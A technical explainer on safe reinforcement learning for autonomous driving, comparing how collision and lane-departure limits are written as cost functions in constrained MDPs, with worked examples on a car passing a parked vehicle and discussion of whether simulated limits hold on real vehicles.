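# Collision and lane-departure limits as cost functions in reinforcement learning for driving, and whether they hold on real vehicles

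## Driving as a problem of reward under safety limits

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. For driving, the program learns a policy, a rule that maps what the vehicle observes to steering and acceleration. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy should make as much progress as possible while keeping collisions, lane departures or other unsafe events below limits that the designer sets in advance. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) call this a prominent approach to autonomous driving, but note that an overly cautious policy drives inefficiently and one that explores aggressively risks breaking the limits.

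Most of what follows uses the example of a car driving along a 200-metre stretch of two-lane road with a vehicle parked in its lane at the halfway mark. The car has to follow its lane, move out to pass the parked vehicle, and move back in.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, heading and speed and the positions of other road users. The policy usually receives only part of it. For example, the motorway planner in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) gives its policy the relative position and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane, the car's own velocity and heading, and its distance from the road edges and the target lane. The *action* is what the policy outputs at each time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration. The *reward* is the number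 that scores the step. The example car earns 1 point per metre of progress. An *episode* is one attempt at the road, which ends when the car reaches the far end, crashes or runs out of time. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. A *simulator* is a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action, including the motion of other traffic and the readings that the car's sensors would give.

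### The constrained problem

Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the *cost*, a non-negative number for unsafe behaviour at each time step. The car might have two. The first is 1 at a step where it hits something and 0 otherwise, which makes it an indicator cost. The second is the car's lateral deviation, the sideways distance in metres between a reference point on the vehicle and the lane centre line. The formal model that combines reward and costs is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and researchers commonly cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book for it. It asks for the policy that solves

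$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ counts time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The reward function is $r$, and the discount factor is $\gamma$. There are $m$ costs; $c_i$ is the $i$-th, and $d_i$ is its cost limit, also called a budget or threshold. The expected value $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that could occur when $\pi$ drives. Episodes differ because starting positions and traffic behavior vary, and because many policies pick their actions partly at random. The expected reward return is $J_R$, and the expected return for cost $i$ is $J_{C_i}$. "Markov" means that the probabilities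 of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

Papers differ in how they discount cost and write its limit. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one discount factor for reward and cost in training a policy to cross intersections without signals, while Fischer and colleagues use a separate factor for cost. *Safe CoR* (2024) writes the limit as $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is the discounted sum of a cost of $d$ at every step over an infinite horizon, so $d$ can be read as an acceptable average cost per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on the discounted sum is 100 times the per-step limit, so a reported "cost limit of 0.1" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper uses.

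### A penalty sets a price, a limit sets a level

A designer could drop the constraint, subtract a fixed penalty of $K$ points from the reward for each crash, and maximise the result. If the example car hits the parked vehicle, it has collected 100 points by then and finishes with $100-K$. If it never sets off, it has 0. With $K=50$, crashing therefore scores higher than staying put. Raising $K$ to 1,900 reverses this ordering, but a policy that crashes in one trip out of ten now averages $0.9\times200+0.1\times(100-1{,}900)=0$, the same as not driving, and any slightly safer policy scores higher than not driving. For this reward, the break-even point is $K$ metres per crash, so the choice of penalty sets how many metres of driving offset one crash.

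Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on rewards from the research literature. Of the ten papers they studied closely, nine allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine rewards ranked a drive that crashes halfway through above staying parked. The team then worked out each reward's break-even distance per collision. None of the nine distances was longer than the team's rough estimate of how far a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives per collision. Even the strictest reward would have ranked a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver no lower than staying parked. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020, one came from a racing game, and the calculation leaves out discounting. The figures describe older work, but the same calculation applies to any reward with a fixed crash penalty.

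A large collision penalty, even a realistic one, may stall learning, because the policy crashes constantly early in training and the best thing it can do is stand still. Knox and colleagues say a designer can start with a low weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Constrained training does something similar automatically, with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls while it does not. The introduction to OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated test tasks from 2019, compares fixed penalties with constraints using the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets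 it.

One practical reason to use limits is that penalty coefficients are hard to tune. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints across deep learning, notes that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own because it only weighs one quantity against others in different units. In its example, which is not about driving, a designer wants a network with at least half of its parameters set to zero, and finding a penalty that achieves this takes seven complete training runs. A limit has the same unit as the cost, so a designer can specify "no more than one collision per thousand trips" before training, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Lowering a penalty coefficient, by contrast, can look like routine tuning even when it relaxes a safety requirement.

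Ramirez and colleagues also argue that in some problems no penalty works. Their example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. Every penalty coefficient below 1 gives a point that violates the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives the point where $\sin x$ is zero and $\cos x$ is largest. No coefficient gives the correct answer, which lies between these points. This objection is weaker for the CMDP than for deep learning in general. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a software package for comparing safe methods on driving tasks, relies on a published proof of strong duality for the expected-cost problem, which roughly means that a suitable weight exists in principle. But its value is unknown until the problem is solved, so the argument about tuning still applies.

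A designer need not turn every quantity into a cost. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept penalties for soft preferences. Fischer and colleagues put closeness to a reference lane into the reward and reserve the cost for dangerous proximity to other vehicles. In the running example, however, rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre discourages the manoeuvre that gets it past the parked vehicle. Knox and colleagues class lane-centre terms as hints about how to drive rather than measures of what a drive should achieve, and warn that a policy can collect reward for following such hints at the expense of good driving. Moving lateral deviation into a cost removes the incentive to stay close to the lane centre once the limit is met, but the limit must still leave room to pass.

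### Limits on the average, on the probability and at every step

The constraint in the CMDP applies to an average, which can hide large differences between episodes. Suppose the example car incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it comes within half a metre of the parked vehicle, and the policy produces only two kinds of episode, shown here for the five steps around the manoeuvre.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
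|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A: distance to parked vehicle (m) | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Trajectory A: cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trajectory B: distance to parked vehicle (m) | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Trajectory B: cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy produces trajectory A, with cost 0, in nine episodes out of ten and trajectory B, with cost 1, in the other. Without discounting, its expected cost return is $0.9\times0+0.1\times1=0.1$, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1 on the average.

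A limit on the probability of any violation caps the fraction of episodes that contain at least one unsafe step, however many unsafe steps each contains. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists it under its name from control theory, the joint chance constraint. The example policy violates in 10% of episodes, so it meets a limit of 10% but not one of 5%. If the car in trajectory B had stayed within half a metre for three steps, the average cost would have been 0.3, but the probability would still have been 10%.

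A state-wise constraint requires $c_i(s_t,a_t)\le w_i$ at every step of every episode, where $w_i$ is the largest cost allowed at a single step. With $w_i=0$, the policy fails because of step 3 in trajectory B, however many other episodes have no violations. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version that bounds the *expected* cost at each step. The expected cost at step 3 is 0.1, so the same policy would satisfy a limit of 0.1 under this version.

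For an indicator cost without discounting, the probability of any violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a policy that keeps the average at or below 0.1 also keeps the probability at or below 10%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the average can conservatively replace a limit on the probability, which is much harder to optimise directly. The inequality no longer holds in general when costs are discounted. Zhang and colleagues state their aim in driving as zero cost at every step, yet for four of their five algorithms they set a cost limit of 0.1 and a cost discount factor of 0.99. If the limit applies to the discounted sum from the start of an episode, a single collision at step 200 adds only $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$, so a policy could crash there in almost three episodes out of four and still meet the limit. The average, the probability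 and the state-wise requirement coincide only at a limit of exactly zero, since non-negative costs can average zero only if they practically never occur.

The right limit for driving depends on what the cost measures. A limit on the sum of costs suits quantities that accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery charge until the next charging point. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite collision avoidance by autonomous cars as a clear example of a state-wise constraint, because whether a car is touching something depends on its current state, not on an average. Even so, most of the ready-made software that Wachi and colleagues survey limits a sum of costs, usually its expected value. This is largely for convenience, since an expected cost return has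 the same mathematical form as the reward return and existing algorithms can estimate both in the same way. Stricter limits also usually reduce the reward. With a limit on expected cost, however, the CMDP guarantee is statistical and does not prohibit any individual violation, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains for an industrial process with a maximum temperature.

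### Why training happens in simulation

A policy trained by trial and error learns that a steering angle leads into a parked vehicle by choosing that angle. Most of the methods that Wachi and colleagues list for limiting expected cumulative cost aim to satisfy the limit once training has converged, and don't guarantee it during training. Zhang and colleagues say some older constrained algorithms need tens of millions of interactions. At ten steps per second, ten million steps take more than eleven days of uninterrupted driving. In a simulator, a crash damages nothing, and the program can run the same stretch of road thousands of times to estimate an average cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical, but expected more training to move to real systems because the real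 world is hard to simulate.

Training in simulation also means that the expected value in the constraint is an average over simulated episodes, with simulated tyres, sensors and traffic. Events have different probabilities on a real road, so the same policy has a different cost return there, which someone has to measure separately. The *sim-to-real gap* is the set of differences between simulator and reality that change how a policy behaves. A common response is *domain randomization*, which means training across many simulators with varied physical or visual parameters, such as tyre grip, sensor delay or lighting, so that the policy does not depend on one setting. *Zero-shot transfer* means putting the policy on hardware without any training on data from that hardware. The example car would then encounter its first real parked vehicle after training that had enforced the collision limit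 only in simulation.

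## Writing collision avoidance as a cost

The simplest collision cost is an indicator. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, built a driving simulator with a safety task in which broken-down vehicles and traffic cones stand at random places on the road, and hitting one incurs a cost. Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison of safe methods in this simulator with the cost

$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1,&\text{if the car collides or leaves the road,}\\0,&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

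The collision cost was chosen because it carries over from one driving task to another without hand-tuning. It depends only on what happened at the current step, so it doesn't require predicting what other road users will do.

Merging the two events into one indicator loses the record of which one occurred. Suppose one policy hits the parked vehicle in 2% of episodes and never leaves the road, while another never hits it but runs off the road in 2%. If each event lasts one step, both policies have the same undiscounted cost return, so any limit on that return either allows both or rules out both. Replacing collisions with road exits one for one leaves the cost unchanged, whether the verge is flat grass or a ditch. The indicator is also 1 whether the car hits a traffic cone or a vehicle.

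*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), on learning to drive from recorded data, treats collisions and departures from the drivable area as the same event in its reward. It scores driving in chunks of 32 steps (3.2 seconds) and gives a chunk a return of −5 if the car collides or goes more than half a metre outside the drivable area at any point. With the half-metre allowance, a wheel on the line at least doesn't count as a crash.

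The obvious fix is to give each event its own cost and limit, but the costs can then conflict. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, give the example of an intersection where a cyclist cuts in ahead while another vehicle tailgates, so braking lowers one risk and raises the other. When they examined a standard constrained algorithm during training, the policy changes that would reduce one cost often worked partly against those that would reduce another, so the two could cancel out. Their method keeps a separate estimate of each cost and adjusts the weights between them as the situation changes.

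### When the crash happens and how long it lasts

If a crash ends the episode, the undiscounted cost return is at most 1, and its average is the fraction of episodes with a crash. A limit of 0.02 then means a crash in at most 2% of episodes. If the episode continues and each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, a car that scrapes along a parked vehicle for 12 steps accumulates a cost of 12, while one that hits it hard and bounces clear after a single step accumulates a cost of 1. The same limit would then allow the scrape in one episode out of 600 and the hard impact in one out of 50.

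Ending the episode also changes the total reward. The example car loses the 100 points it could have earned beyond the parked vehicle, which acts as an implicit crash penalty. If the reward is negative at every step, the effect reverses, because crashing early avoids further losses. Fischer and colleagues start from such a reward, which subtracts squared errors in speed and lane position, but convert it to a number between 0 and 1 for training. They did this for stability, and it also removes the incentive to crash early.

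Zhang and colleagues tried both arrangements with Recovery RL, a method that hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk is too high. The original method assumes that an episode stops at the first unsafe step. In their driving tasks, this made it intractable for the policy to learn the skills it needed, so they let episodes continue. They kept the original estimate of risk, however:

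$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

The factor $1-c_t$ removes all cost after the first unsafe step, so the estimate stays between 0 and 1 no matter how long the contact lasts. The car can therefore keep driving in the simulator after a crash, and the constraint still counts only the first crash.

Discounting makes a crash count less the later it happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash adds about 0.90 to the cost return at step 10 but only 0.13 at step 200. A limit of 0.02 on the discounted sum therefore allows crashes in about 2% of episodes ($0.02/0.90$) if they happen at step 10, but in about 15% ($0.02/0.13$) if they happen at step 200.

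In the running example, the parked vehicle is 100 metres ahead. At 10 m/s and ten steps per second, the car reaches it at step 100, and the limit permits a crash in 5.5% of episodes. At 5 m/s, the car reaches it at step 200, and the permitted rate rises to 15%. Driving slowly is usually safer, but here it also loosens the limit, which no designer would intend. A discount factor of 0.999 for the cost mostly removes this effect. A crash at step 200 then has a discounted cost of 0.82, and the permitted rate is 2.4%. Dropping the discount removes the effect entirely when episodes have a fixed maximum length.

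### Weighting a crash by its severity

An indicator gives a touch at walking pace the same cost as an impact at full speed. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a paper on transferring policies from simulation to robots, wanted to penalise smashing into an obstacle more than touching it softly. Their RaceCar task, in which a small car drives to a goal past three fixed obstacles, uses

$$c_t=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}\left[\lVert x_t-p_i\rVert<\rho_i\right]E^k_t+\mathbb{1}\left[x_t\notin\mathcal{V}\right].$$

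Here $x_t$ is the car's position, $p_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the position and radius of obstacle $i$, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the permitted rectangular arena. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The car's kinetic energy, $E^k_t$, is half its mass times its speed squared. The cost at each step is the car's kinetic energy if it is inside an obstacle's radius, plus 1 if it is outside the arena. The obstacles never move, so the cost does not model other road users.

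The formula adds an energy to a unitless number, so the balance between its two terms depends on the car's mass and speed. If the program measures energy in joules, a 2 kg model car at 1 m/s has an energy of 1 joule, and a step inside an obstacle has the same cost as a step outside the arena. At 3 m/s, the step inside the obstacle has nine times that cost. A 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s has an energy of 75,000 joules, so the cost of leaving the road would be negligible compared with that of a collision unless the designer rescaled one of the terms.

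Adding the cost at every step also weakens the speed weighting. If a car drives straight through the radius at constant speed, doubling the speed quadruples the cost per step but halves the number of steps inside, so the total only doubles. A car stopped inside the radius adds no cost. A limit on this cost also no longer limits how often the car crashes, because one collision with a cost of 10 in every ten episodes gives the same average as one with a cost of 1 in every episode.

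### Costs that rise before contact

Indicator and severity costs are both zero until the car touches something. Other costs are meant to measure danger before contact, which requires some assumption about what happens next.

| Built from | Input | Output | Assumed behaviour of other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Gap and closing speed | Seconds until contact, converted to a charge below a threshold | They keep their present speed and direction |
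| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Speeds, response time, limits on acceleration and braking | Minimum safe distance in metres | They do the worst thing the stated limits allow |
| Safety index | Distance and its rate of change, before and after a step | A number that is positive when danger appears or fails to shrink | No explicit prediction; the simulated traffic supplies the next state |
| Reachability value | Obstacle's relative position and heading; car's forward, sideways and turning speeds | A number from 0 to 1 | The obstacle stands still |

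**Time to collision**, in its simplest form, is the distance to an obstacle divided by the relative speed (*Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). The example car, travelling at 10 m/s and 30 metres behind the parked vehicle, has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

Papers convert time to collision into a penalty in different ways. For a threshold of 4 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds, the lane-changing paper squares the shortfall in seconds, which gives 4. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) squares the shortfall as a fraction of the threshold, which gives 0.25. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) puts $(2/4)^2-1=-0.75$ into the reward and adds −50 for a crash. These are planning costs and reward terms, not costs under a limit, but the choice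 of formula would matter just as much in a constrained problem, because the same limit would permit very different driving.

*CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving by several automated vehicles, sets a limit on a cost that is a weighted sum of a collision indicator and a time-to-collision term for the nearest vehicles in front and behind. Close following without a crash can therefore count toward the same limit as a crash, and how much each counts depends on the two weights.

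Assuming constant speed can overstate or understate the risk. The example car has to approach the parked vehicle to pass it, so at 10 m/s and with a 4-second threshold, the plain formula starts assigning a cost 40 metres away, even if the car is about to move out. Conversely, a car travelling at 20 m/s three metres behind another at the same speed has no closing speed, so its time to collision is infinite and its cost is zero, although it would hit the front car if that car braked hard. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* reduces the first problem by calculating in two dimensions, with an ellipse around the region where the vehicles would overlap. It still treats the result as a soft penalty and adds an independent safety supervisor.

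**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.** The braking problem is the starting point for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye. They observe that no car can guarantee never to be in an accident, since a car boxed in by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Their aim is that an automated car should never *cause* one. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

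$$d_{\text{long}}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+.$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. During its response time $\rho$ the rear car does the worst it can and accelerates at $a$, after which it brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The distance is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers. (*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes $a$ as the front vehicle's acceleration, but the formula applies it to the rear one.)

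The safe distance is 43 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a=3$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². The three-metre gap, which had an infinite time to collision, is far shorter than this and so counts as a violation.

The sideways distance uses the same reasoning. Let car 1 be to the left of car 2, with sideways speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ that are positive towards the right. Each car accelerates towards the other at $a_y$ during the response time, reaching $v_1'=v_1+a_y\rho$ and $v_2'=v_2-a_y\rho$, and then brakes sideways at $b_y$:

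$$d_{\text{lat}}=\mu+\left[\frac{v_1+v_1'}{2}\rho+\frac{(v_1')^2}{2b_y}-\left(\frac{v_2+v_2'}{2}\rho-\frac{(v_2')^2}{2b_y}\right)\right]_+,$$

where $\mu$ is a small margin for the weaving that every car does within its lane. With $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a_y=0.2$ and $b_y=0.8$ m/s², two cars travelling parallel need only 6 centimetres plus the margin. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.3 metres plus the margin.

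A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. A car can therefore pass a parked vehicle, because the lateral gap is sufficient even when the longitudinal gap is zero. A designer could turn this rule into a cost of 1 whenever both distances are too short, or a cost based on the size of the shortfall. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) does something similar in a driving reward, using a risk term based on RSS instead of time to collision. It acknowledges that RSS began as a safety framework, not a measure of risk.

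An RSS cost and a collision indicator can give different results even when both are correct. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives the example of a crash that follows another vehicle's reckless cut-in. The automated car is not responsible under RSS, but the indicator still counts the crash as a cost. A policy that causes no RSS violations may still crash, so a designer has to decide whether the limit is meant to control RSS violations or crashes.

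**The safety index.** Fischer and colleagues' motorway planner uses a quantity from control theory, a safety index that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones:

$$\phi(s)=(\sigma+d_{\min})^n-d^n-k\dot d.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other vehicle, $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are tuning parameters. $\dot d$ must be the rate of change of $d$, negative when the gap is closing, for the index to rise as two vehicles approach each other. When the vehicles are in different lanes, the team sets the lengthwise part of this rate to zero so that overtaking does not register as an impending crash.

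The cost compares the index before and after a step:

$$c(s,a)=\max\left\{\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\},\,-0.1\right\}.$$

From a safe state, the next state $s'$ must also be safe, and from an unsafe state, the index $\phi$ must fall by at least the small amount $\eta$. Suppose $\phi$ is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so the next value must be at most 2.9. If it is 3.2, the cost is $3.2-2.9=0.3$. If it is 2.5, the difference is −0.4, which the outer maximum raises to −0.1. A car that is too close but backing away therefore incurs no positive cost, whereas a plain distance threshold would keep penalizing it.

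This cost can be negative, unlike costs in the CMDP definition. In an ordinary sum, three steps at −0.1 cancel a violation of 0.3. Fischer and colleagues say the floor of −0.1 keeps the policy from becoming highly conservative. They also say they did not formally prove one of the two conditions for a valid index, the one about whether the car stays inside the safe set.

Fischer and colleagues found that a policy trained with a cost of this kind can still often collide or leave the road. They trained one policy with the index as a constraint and another with no constraint, and scored both on actual collisions and road exits. By the end of training, the constrained policy's failure rate was less than half that of the other. In a test of 1,000 episodes, however, it still failed in 31% of episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic. The full SRMPC system, in which a conventional planner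 optimises the policy's trajectory over a short horizon at every step, failed in 22% and 35%, compared with 63% and 79% for the conventional planner alone. Because the score combines collisions and road exits, it is unclear how many of these failures were collisions.

**The reachability value.** A car can be clear of every obstacle and still be certain to crash, because it's going too fast to stop and is too close to steer round. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding such states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a car that has to swerve round a stationary obstacle on a slippery road.

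They begin with a function $h$ of the car's present state that is positive when something is already wrong. One part measures the overlap between two rectangles, the car and the obstacle. The other measures whether the car is still stable or has begun to spin or slide. A smooth version of the maximum combines them, so either problem is enough to make the state unsafe. The reachability value $V$ is then the highest value of $h$ that lies ahead if the car is controlled as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. If $V$ is zero or less, some way of driving avoids trouble. The cost is

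$$c=\text{clip}\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon_V},\,0,\,1\right),$$

which is zero in every state from which the car can still escape, rises once it cannot, and stops at 1. The constant $\epsilon_V$ sets how quickly it rises.

Computing $V$ exactly is impractical for a realistic vehicle, so Jiang and colleagues learned it from data. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, a Changan Deepal SL03, and the team expanded the recordings to about 4.4 million samples by mirroring and shifting them. For a state $x$ followed by $x'$, training moves the estimate towards

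$$(1-\gamma)\,h(x)+\gamma\max\{h(x),\,V(x')\}.$$

This target uses the recorded next state, whereas the theory uses the worst next state a disturbance could produce. The learned value therefore reflects only disturbances that occurred during the recorded drives.

In simulation, the team compared this cost with one based directly on $h$, which measures only the present state. Over ten random seeds, the policies trained with each cost avoided the obstacle every time. The policy with the reachability cost also returned to its lane and reached the target every time, while the other did so in 70% of runs. A third policy, with the reachability cost but a simpler rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier, reached the target in 90%. These gaps are in recovery after the swerve, not in collisions, and with ten seeds they may amount to only a few runs.

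Jiang and colleagues also tested the policy on the real car, at about 15 m/s on a slippery surface with electronic stability control off. In the comparison they report, $V$ never rose above −0.031 with the learned policy or −0.022 with a conventional controller, so the safety cost, as defined, was zero throughout for both. The learned policy was smoother, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the conventional controller. This is a rare case in which the training cost can be computed from measurements on a full-size vehicle, but one comparison is not enough to establish an average cost return or a collision rate.

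### Sparse signals, false alarms and the assumed model

The main weakness of an indicator cost is that a policy learns from it only by crashing, which happens less often as the policy improves. If a policy crashes on average once per 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, one step in 200,000 has a non-zero cost. A batch of 1,000 episodes then has a 37% chance of containing no crash, which makes it look the same as a perfect driver's batch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version of this for testing, showing that 1/p trials can easily miss an accident of probability p. Forward-looking costs provide a signal on many more steps, and Jiang and colleagues note that continuous ones also separate slight violations from severe ones.

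The published comparisons do not show how much the denser signal from a forward-looking cost helps. Fischer and colleagues compared their index with no constraint, and Jiang and colleagues compared two continuous costs. Neither experiment compared a forward-looking cost with a crash indicator while holding everything else equal.

Earlier signals bring more false alarms. In the running example at 10 m/s, a time-to-collision cost with a 4-second threshold becomes positive 40 metres from the parked vehicle. RSS, with the values used above, requires 22 metres as long as the car has not moved far enough sideways. A reachability cost would become positive only when the car could no longer escape. If the car can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², shifting 3 metres takes about 1.4 seconds, or 14 metres of road, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. A policy under a tight time-to-collision limit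 would therefore have to slow down or move out much earlier than the manoeuvre requires. Neither Fischer and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report how often their costs were positive in situations that would have ended safely.

Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object on these grounds to judging automated cars by how often a human driver has to intervene. Near-accidents are more frequent than accidents and easier to count, but the relation between the two probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases. The same applies to a policy that has learned to keep a predictive cost low, so it must be scored separately on actual collisions, as Fischer and colleagues did.

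A predictive cost is also reliable only if its assumptions about the road are correct. In the RSS example at 20 m/s, raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the safe distance from 43 to 24 metres, so a designer who overestimates the tyres' grip can remove nearly half that distance without changing the cost limit. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that RSS also needs correct measurements, and that changes in the environment can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules.

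Assumptions about other drivers matter just as much. Fischer and colleagues disabled lane changes by the surrounding traffic, so their policy never encountered a vehicle cutting in. Jiang and colleagues used a stationary obstacle in their experiments and left moving obstacles and changing grip to future work. If the parked vehicle in the running example pulled out as the car drew level, a collision indicator would still record the crash correctly, but a reachability value learned for stationary obstacles could remain at zero until too late to steer away.

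## Writing lane departure as a cost

Unlike most predictive collision costs, a lane cost needs no assumption about what other road users will do, but it does need a map to locate the lane. Most versions start from lateral deviation, and some add the *heading error*, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the lane.

### Measuring the car's position in its lane

A simulator's map can store the centre line of each lane as a row of points, called waypoints, each with the direction of the lane at that point. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) took both measurements from waypoints in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. For a car at position $(x,y)$ with heading $\psi$, the program can find the nearest waypoint $(x_q,y_q)$, look up the lane direction $\psi_q$ there, and compute

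$$e=-(x-x_q)\sin\psi_q+(y-y_q)\cos\psi_q,\qquad e_\psi=\psi-\psi_q.$$

The lateral deviation $e$ is positive to the left of the centre line and negative to the right, and $e_\psi$ is the heading error.

The formula leaves out how far the waypoint is ahead of or behind the car. Using the plain distance to the nearest waypoint would give a centred car a deviation of 1 metre when it was midway between two waypoints 2 metres apart. The program also has to keep measuring from the lane the car is supposed to be in. If it picks the nearest waypoint in any lane, the deviation in 3.5-metre lanes cannot exceed 1.75 metres, and a car in the middle of the oncoming lane has a deviation of zero. A real vehicle has to estimate all of this from its sensors, with errors that the simulator's map does not have.

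Suppose the example car is 1.9 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, with its reference point in the middle, and its lane is 3.5 metres wide. If the car is parallel to the lane, it touches the line when its deviation reaches $(3.5-1.9)/2=0.8$ metres. If it points 5 degrees towards the line, its front corner touches at a deviation of only 0.61 metres. A limit on deviation alone misses such crossings, so a cost meant to count them should check the car's corners or wheels against the line.

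### What each form permits

Two hypothetical cars show how much the choice of formula matters. Car A spends 90% of its time 0.05 metres off centre and the other 10% 1.5 metres off centre, with its side 0.7 metres over the line. Car B stays 0.25 metres off centre throughout and never comes near the line.

| Cost at each step | Formula | Average for car A | Average for car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | $\lvert e_t\rvert$ | 0.195 m | 0.25 m |
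| Squared deviation | $e_t^2$ | 0.227 m² | 0.063 m² |
| Line crossing | $\mathbb{1}[\lvert e_t\rvert>0.8]$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Deviation beyond a 0.4 m band | $\max(0,\lvert e_t\rvert-0.4)$ | 0.11 m | 0 m |
| Off-road | $\mathbb{1}[\text{any part of the car is off the road}]$ | 0 or 0.10 | 0 |

Under a limit of 0.2 metres on the **mean absolute deviation**, car A passes and car B fails. Any car within this limit can spend up to $0.2/0.8=25\%$ of its time on or over the line. Guaranteeing at most 1% would require a limit of 8 millimetres, which no car could keep to. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for lane keeping, with a limit in decimetres.

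**Squaring the deviation** makes large errors count for more. A limit of 0.04 m², the square of 0.2 metres, rules out car A by a wide margin and cuts the maximum time on or over the line to about 6%. But it also rules out car B, and it still allows a 1.5-metre excursion like car A's for nearly 2% of the time, or about ten seconds of a ten-minute drive.

The **line-crossing indicator** separates the two cars correctly. It assigns no cost to any position inside the lane, even with the wheels a centimetre from the line, and it assigns the same cost to a tyre on the line as to a car entirely in the oncoming lane. Like the collision indicator, it gives a policy nothing to learn from until the car makes the mistake.

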